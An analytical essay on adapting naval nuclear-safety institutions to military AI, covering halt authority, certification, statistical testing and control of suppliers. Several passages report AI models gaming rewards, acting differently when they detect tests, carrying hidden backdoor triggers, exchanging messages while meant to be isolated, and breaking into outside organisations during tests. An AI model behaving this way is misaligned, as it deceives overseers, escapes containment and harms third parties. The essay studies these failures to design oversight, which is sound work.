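Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, the naval officers who wrote the 2019 War on the Rocks article, complained that the Navy's AI work was small, lacked urgency and kept losing money to older programmes. They wanted an office with the money to build one important AI-enabled weapon. The head of the office would answer to the Chief of Naval Operations and control the office's structure, training and choice of staff. Military officers, rather than the companies that built the weapon, would oversee it. Operators would study some theory, as reactor operators do, with "an emphasis on rejecting blind trust of algorithms", and would get extra pay to keep them from leaving for industry.

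McLemore and Jimenez also saw that some of Rickover's power came from outside the Navy, through the Atomic Energy Commission. They proposed a signed agreement with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as a substitute, which would have given a naval AI office much weaker outside authority. Unlike the commission, the center belonged to the same department as the Navy and existed to spread the use of AI. The Pentagon merged it into another office in 2022, so a naval office that relied on it would have had to renegotiate that authority after about three years.

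Ryan Hilger, a Navy engineering officer, drew on the same history in 2018. He thought AI was closer to nuclear propulsion than to nuclear weapons, because it would help the services fight better without changing the nature of war. His main lesson was that a new technology needs a powerful sponsor, like the admiral who protected Rickover's project. He also admired Rickover for starting with a submarine reactor, which was a harder problem than a power station on land. Starting with the hardest problem is risky for AI, because the hardest military uses are often those where a mistake does the most harm. Rickover reduced the risk by building a prototype on land before the submarine sailed.

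*Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) proposes that a general lead the service's adoption of AI for six years, extendable to ten. Sweeney, an Air Force officer on a fellowship at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that commanders need a year to learn a job and lose influence after 18 months, so a two-year command gives them about six useful months. He cites Rickover and Schriever as leaders who stayed long enough. But the general's job would be to spread AI, and Sweeney gives him no special power to refuse it. The safety proposals concern more junior people. Engineers in each unit would look for ways that operators misuse a tool, and units would first try new tools where mistakes matter little. For example, a new fuel-planning program should not first be used on a flight across an ocean.

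Kim (2025), in *Would Admiral Rickover's Method Still Work in Today's Complex Acquisition and S&T Landscape?*, is less confident that anyone could repeat Rickover's success. Since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, one set of officials has decided what each service needs and another has bought it, and priorities can change whenever a new chief arrives. Kim, who served as a Navy engineering officer, thinks that under today's rules "the cost analysis might have killed the program". Clare also blames scattered responsibility for slow innovation. Neither argument shows that a leader with Rickover's powers would use them to keep AI under control.

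### Proposals with a power to stop

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Dietterich (2018) built on the Berkeley research on high reliability organisations. He argued that in dangerous work the people and the AI together must form such an organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. His example was face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91 per cent of the total. A police force could cope by having someone check every alarm before officers act, but an officer with the same software in a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, has no time to check.

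This test is useful because it assesses how people will use a model, and the same software can pass in one setting and fail in another. Dietterich was less convincing when he proposed that AI should monitor the human team for signs of overconfidence or complacency and halt operations when it detected them, because someone would first have to show that the AI could detect complacency reliably. McLemore and Jimenez also pointed out that shutting down a system during a fight may not be the safest course.

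*"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI, asks whether AI companies could become high reliability organisations in time. It discusses a plan to use weaker models to help make stronger ones safe, and to stop if the next model looks too dangerous. The author thinks stopping will be hard because the warning signs may be subtle, the people who were building the next model will need other work, and anyone who disagrees can take their knowledge to a less careful company. The post also describes a group of five hospitals in Iowa that adopted the methods of reliable organisations and reported far fewer serious safety events over about eight years. The author isn't sure what the hospitals' figures measure, so they are weak evidence that the methods worked, but better evidence that changing an organisation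 takes years, even in hospitals, where failures as serious as a patient's death are easy to see.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan, written for a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The paper takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. Under the plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, the long computation in which a model learns. One designated senior person would carry out the order. That person would avoid all contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become good at manipulating people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it to internal watchdogs, perhaps within an hour. A board of technical experts would make the final decision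 on whether to continue.

Congress would give this board legal power over the project. The developers would have to submit a safety case to it before they trained a model, again before anyone used the model inside the project, and again before it got access to new systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Staff who objected on technical grounds could take their case to a panel outside their own chain of command, as they can at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

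The power to halt a training run is particularly suitable for junior staff because a pause, like a halt to flying on a carrier, loses time and money but seldom puts anyone in danger. Safety cases are more of a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full one for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. That conclusion is consistent, but a government that started the project to beat its rivals would find it very hard to accept.

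Other writers would apply existing standards without creating a new organisation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that general-purpose models in defence should meet the same risk thresholds as other dangerous systems. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that AI companies keep safety records based on practice in nuclear energy and aviation software. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, wants the military to accredit models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general (The Cipher Brief, *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*).

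### The case for copying, in four claims

The case for copying the older designs rests on these claims:

1. The designs caused the good safety records of the organisations that used them.
2. Advanced AI shares the features of reactors and submarines that let the designs work.
3. A defence organisation can learn enough to judge the models, and can control the companies that make them.
4. The time this takes is worth losing.

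The evidence for the first claim is mainly the faults that the designs removed, such as *Thresher*'s weak joints, because there have been too few accidents for their number to prove much. But anyone who copies Naval Reactors also needs to know which of its habits mattered, and the AI proposals leave out an important one, Rickover's preference for cautious designs. His principles steered designers away from untried systems and automatic control. An AI office that followed these principles would reject advanced AI for most dangerous jobs. If it ignored them, it would copy Rickover's inspections without the cautious designs that made them easier to pass.

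The Navy has extended its methods to software at least once. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, engineers set up a separate safety programme for submarines with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the crew's steering commands to the rudder and diving planes. They did this before any accident because they recognised similar risks in aircraft. The precedent is encouraging, since SUBSAFE began only after the loss of *Thresher*. But steering software has a fixed job, and engineers can specify what it should do with each command.

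### Why a model is harder to certify than a reactor

Kim draws from Rickover's career the rule that "the science should stop and the engineering must begin". Rickover could follow it because physicists had already done most of the science. Kim counts 45 years from the discovery of the electron to the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Rickover's engineers still had research to do, but they knew what to measure.

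AI engineers have no comparable theory. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) explains that a model's behaviour comes from up to trillions of numbers learned in training, so nobody can predict what it will do by reading its code. The science is also still changing. Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This has made models more capable, but it also rewards them for finding loopholes that only look like success.

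Tests can therefore mislead even when nobody cheats. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end anyway. It had passed every earlier test while pursuing the wrong goal. An inspector who tests the bond in a pipe joint is measuring the property that keeps seawater out, but someone who watches a model succeed doesn't know why it succeeded or whether it would still succeed in a war.

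Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. In certain safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for the previous version. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. Newer models may differ, but certification assumes that a part behaves in the test as it will in service, and somebody has to check this assumption before certifying a model.

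### Certifying the barrier around the model

Nuclear weapons designers couldn't rule out stray electricity, so they put the firing circuits behind a barrier. CNAS recommends a similar approach for AI, in which test teams assume that a model is working against its operators and check whether the limits on its access and the people watching it would contain the damage.

SUBSAFE's methods suit this barrier much better than the model, because the barrier is mostly network connections, passwords and permissions, and engineers can state what each one should allow and check that it does. A connection to the outside world is like an opening in a submarine's hull. Such connections should be few, each should have a recorded test, and anyone who changes one should have to test it again.

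Several incidents in 2026 showed that developers needed such checks. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face made it public. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

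A signed and tested record of each set-up might well have caught Anthropic's mistakes, which resemble a shipyard fitting the wrong pipe. It would have been less certain to stop OpenAI's agents. Unlike seawater, which presses on every joint in a submarine, a capable agent can search for the weak one, and the next version may be better at searching. Engineers would therefore have to retest the barrier whenever the model improved, even if the barrier had not changed.

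### Testing a model that changes every month

Suppose a navy uses a model to summarise maintenance reports, and requires that fewer than one summary in 1,000 leave out a serious fault. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 3,000 summaries with no such omission to be 95 per cent confident that the model meets this requirement. If the supplier changes the model every month and no evidence carries over, they need about 36,000 summaries a year.

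That is feasible for one task. If an expert takes ten minutes to compare each summary with the original report, 36,000 comparisons take 6,000 hours, or the full-time work of three or four people. But the navy may want to use the same model for 50 tasks. Testing them all to this standard would take 1.8 million trials a year and roughly 175 people. A task with a tolerable rate of one failure in 10,000 would need ten times as many trials.

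The test also rejects many good models. A model that leaves out a fault once in 3,000 summaries has a third of the omission rate the navy allows, but only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 summaries without an omission. Bad models occasionally pass too. A model exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if the navy tests 12 such models in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 46 per cent.

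Some evidence might carry over if engineers could show that an update did not change how the model performs the task. Opening one valve does not disturb the valve in the next compartment, so the Navy doesn't have to recertify both. But further training can change how a model behaves on any task, and nobody can yet reliably tell which ones. The Navy could keep one version for a year, which would reduce the number of trials for each task to 3,000. However, it would then be using an older and perhaps less accurate model, and the Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release pushes commanders to update sooner.

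### Certifying a narrow function

The Cipher Brief article suggests having a general-purpose model coordinate the work while smaller programs, each tested for one job, carry it out. Each certificate would then cover one function, which avoids the impossible task of certifying everything a general-purpose model might do.

CIMSEC's *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance* describes a good candidate for control by a technical authority. The article, written by people who have led sailors in maintaining nuclear plants, says that finding the right spare part can take hours. It proposes a small language model aboard the ship, cut off from outside networks, that would search Naval Reactors' manuals and maintenance records. A sailor could check a suggested part against the manual before fitting it. Naval Reactors already controls the plant, so the model would come under an existing technical authority.

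Sweeney suggests choosing such functions by how clearly people can state the rules. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. Driving has rules that people mostly follow, and war has few that anyone can count on. Scheduling four aircraft to refuel in turn from a tanker is hard for a busy pilot, but the problem has a right answer, so testers can check the machine's work, which they can't do for an air campaign plan.

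Narrow certificates only help if people keep to them. A sailor who finds the parts search useful may soon ask the same model whether he can skip a step in the repair, and a notice forbidding this won't always stop him. So the software has to refuse questions outside its certified job, and testers have to check that it does. Restricting models to narrow functions also removes much of what attracted the Pentagon to general-purpose models. That loss may be acceptable for planning a strike, but probably isn't for drafting routine emails.

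### Who understands the models, and who controls the makers

Rickover could be strict with his contractors partly because they built naval reactors for a single customer. An AI company that loses a military contract can sell the same model to millions of other customers, so the Pentagon has much less influence over how the company builds its next model when it refuses to buy. McLemore and Jimenez expected private companies to lead AI "for the foreseeable future" and proposed partnerships with them. These would help the Navy learn but would not give it authority over the companies' engineering.

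Hilger found very few AI experts in the Defense Department in 2018, and wrote that industry paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to new graduates and millions to senior engineers. He thought the department's existing staff could learn the methods, because researchers published most of them. Staff could learn a good deal from published research, but not what a particular company did to a particular model. Kierans and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many AI companies disclosed too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims.

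A buyer can't make up for this just by testing the finished model. CNAS describes work in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The buyer therefore needs records of how the company trained the model, just as the Navy needs the foundry's tests of its steel. CNAS thinks cryptography could let companies prove some facts about training without revealing their secrets, although the most important facts would be harder to prove. Until such proofs work, the buyer has to trust the company's records, as the Navy trusted Bradken's.

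AI companies' own safety rules don't yet match SUBSAFE, which has numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The companies are publishing fuller rules, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lack those features.

CNAS recommends that agencies with sensitive uses buy from at least two developers, so that one company's model can help check another's. But two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. CNAS also suggests keeping outside experts on standby through the government's contracts with AI developers. These experts would know the technology well but would not be independent, because the companies they might have to judge would be paying them.

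The government could solve the supplier problem by building the models itself, as in the project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes. It could then set one standard for pausing without giving an advantage to the least careful American company. But the project would both promote the technology and judge its safety, which was also the weakness of Naval Reactors. The board she describes is meant to prevent this, but it would need its own staff and test results to avoid relying on the project for everything it knew.

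### Whether the delay is bearable

Kim counts 12 years from the first chain reaction to the commissioning of *Nautilus*. Few military leaders would wait that long for AI while rivals were using it. But a defence organisation could start this year, before it had built a full equivalent of Naval Reactors, by giving one engineer authority over one use of AI, including the power to refuse it. It could extend this arrangement to other uses as it hired people who understood them.

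OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely for customers, yet both have paused some training, which suggests that shorter delays are tolerable. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said that it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a new model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

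The pauses are weaker evidence about war, when a few weeks might matter more. But when a developer stops training its next model, troops can usually keep using their current one. The military goes without an improvement, which is less serious than grounding its patrol aircraft.

The pauses don't show that voluntary control is enough. Agents had escaped their limits before most of the pauses began, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead. A defence organisation can't count on a supplier to keep refusing if refusing puts it at a commercial disadvantage.

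### Which parts to copy

Some parts of the older designs need little change because they don't depend on knowing how a model works. A service can name an official who may refuse a use of AI, and give the programme no say over that person's pay or promotion. It can also require objective quality evidence for the limits on a model's access. A developer can let any engineer halt a training run.

Certification needs to change more. A certificate should name the function, the version of the model and the systems the model can reach, and should lapse when any of these changes substantially. Waivers should also expire, because the reasons for granting one may not apply to the next version. Operators need to requalify after large updates. The service can't send representatives like Rickover's into a company that doesn't want them, so its contract has to give it the right to see training records and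 to be told about changes in advance.

Certifying a general-purpose model as a whole does not work at present, because nobody can list everything it might do or define what would count as a pass. A long clean record, which the Navy values highly, also means less when it belongs to a version no longer in use. It would be unwise to let one person both promote AI and judge it. Rickover did both for reactors, but he had decades in the job and could check his judgement against settled physics. Copying only the paperwork could make things worse, because engineers who have to sign uninformative forms learn to sign without checking.

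Under the parts of these designs that carry over to advanced AI, the analyst whose planning model underestimates the number of civilians would know to call the engineer who holds the warrant for estimates of harm to civilians. She could suspend the model's use for those estimates in every headquarters the same day, without knowing why it was wrong, and leave it available for summarising reports. To decide when to restore that use, she would need hundreds or thousands of realistic cases in which someone had already established how many civilians were present. Someone would have to start collecting those cases before the model went into service.
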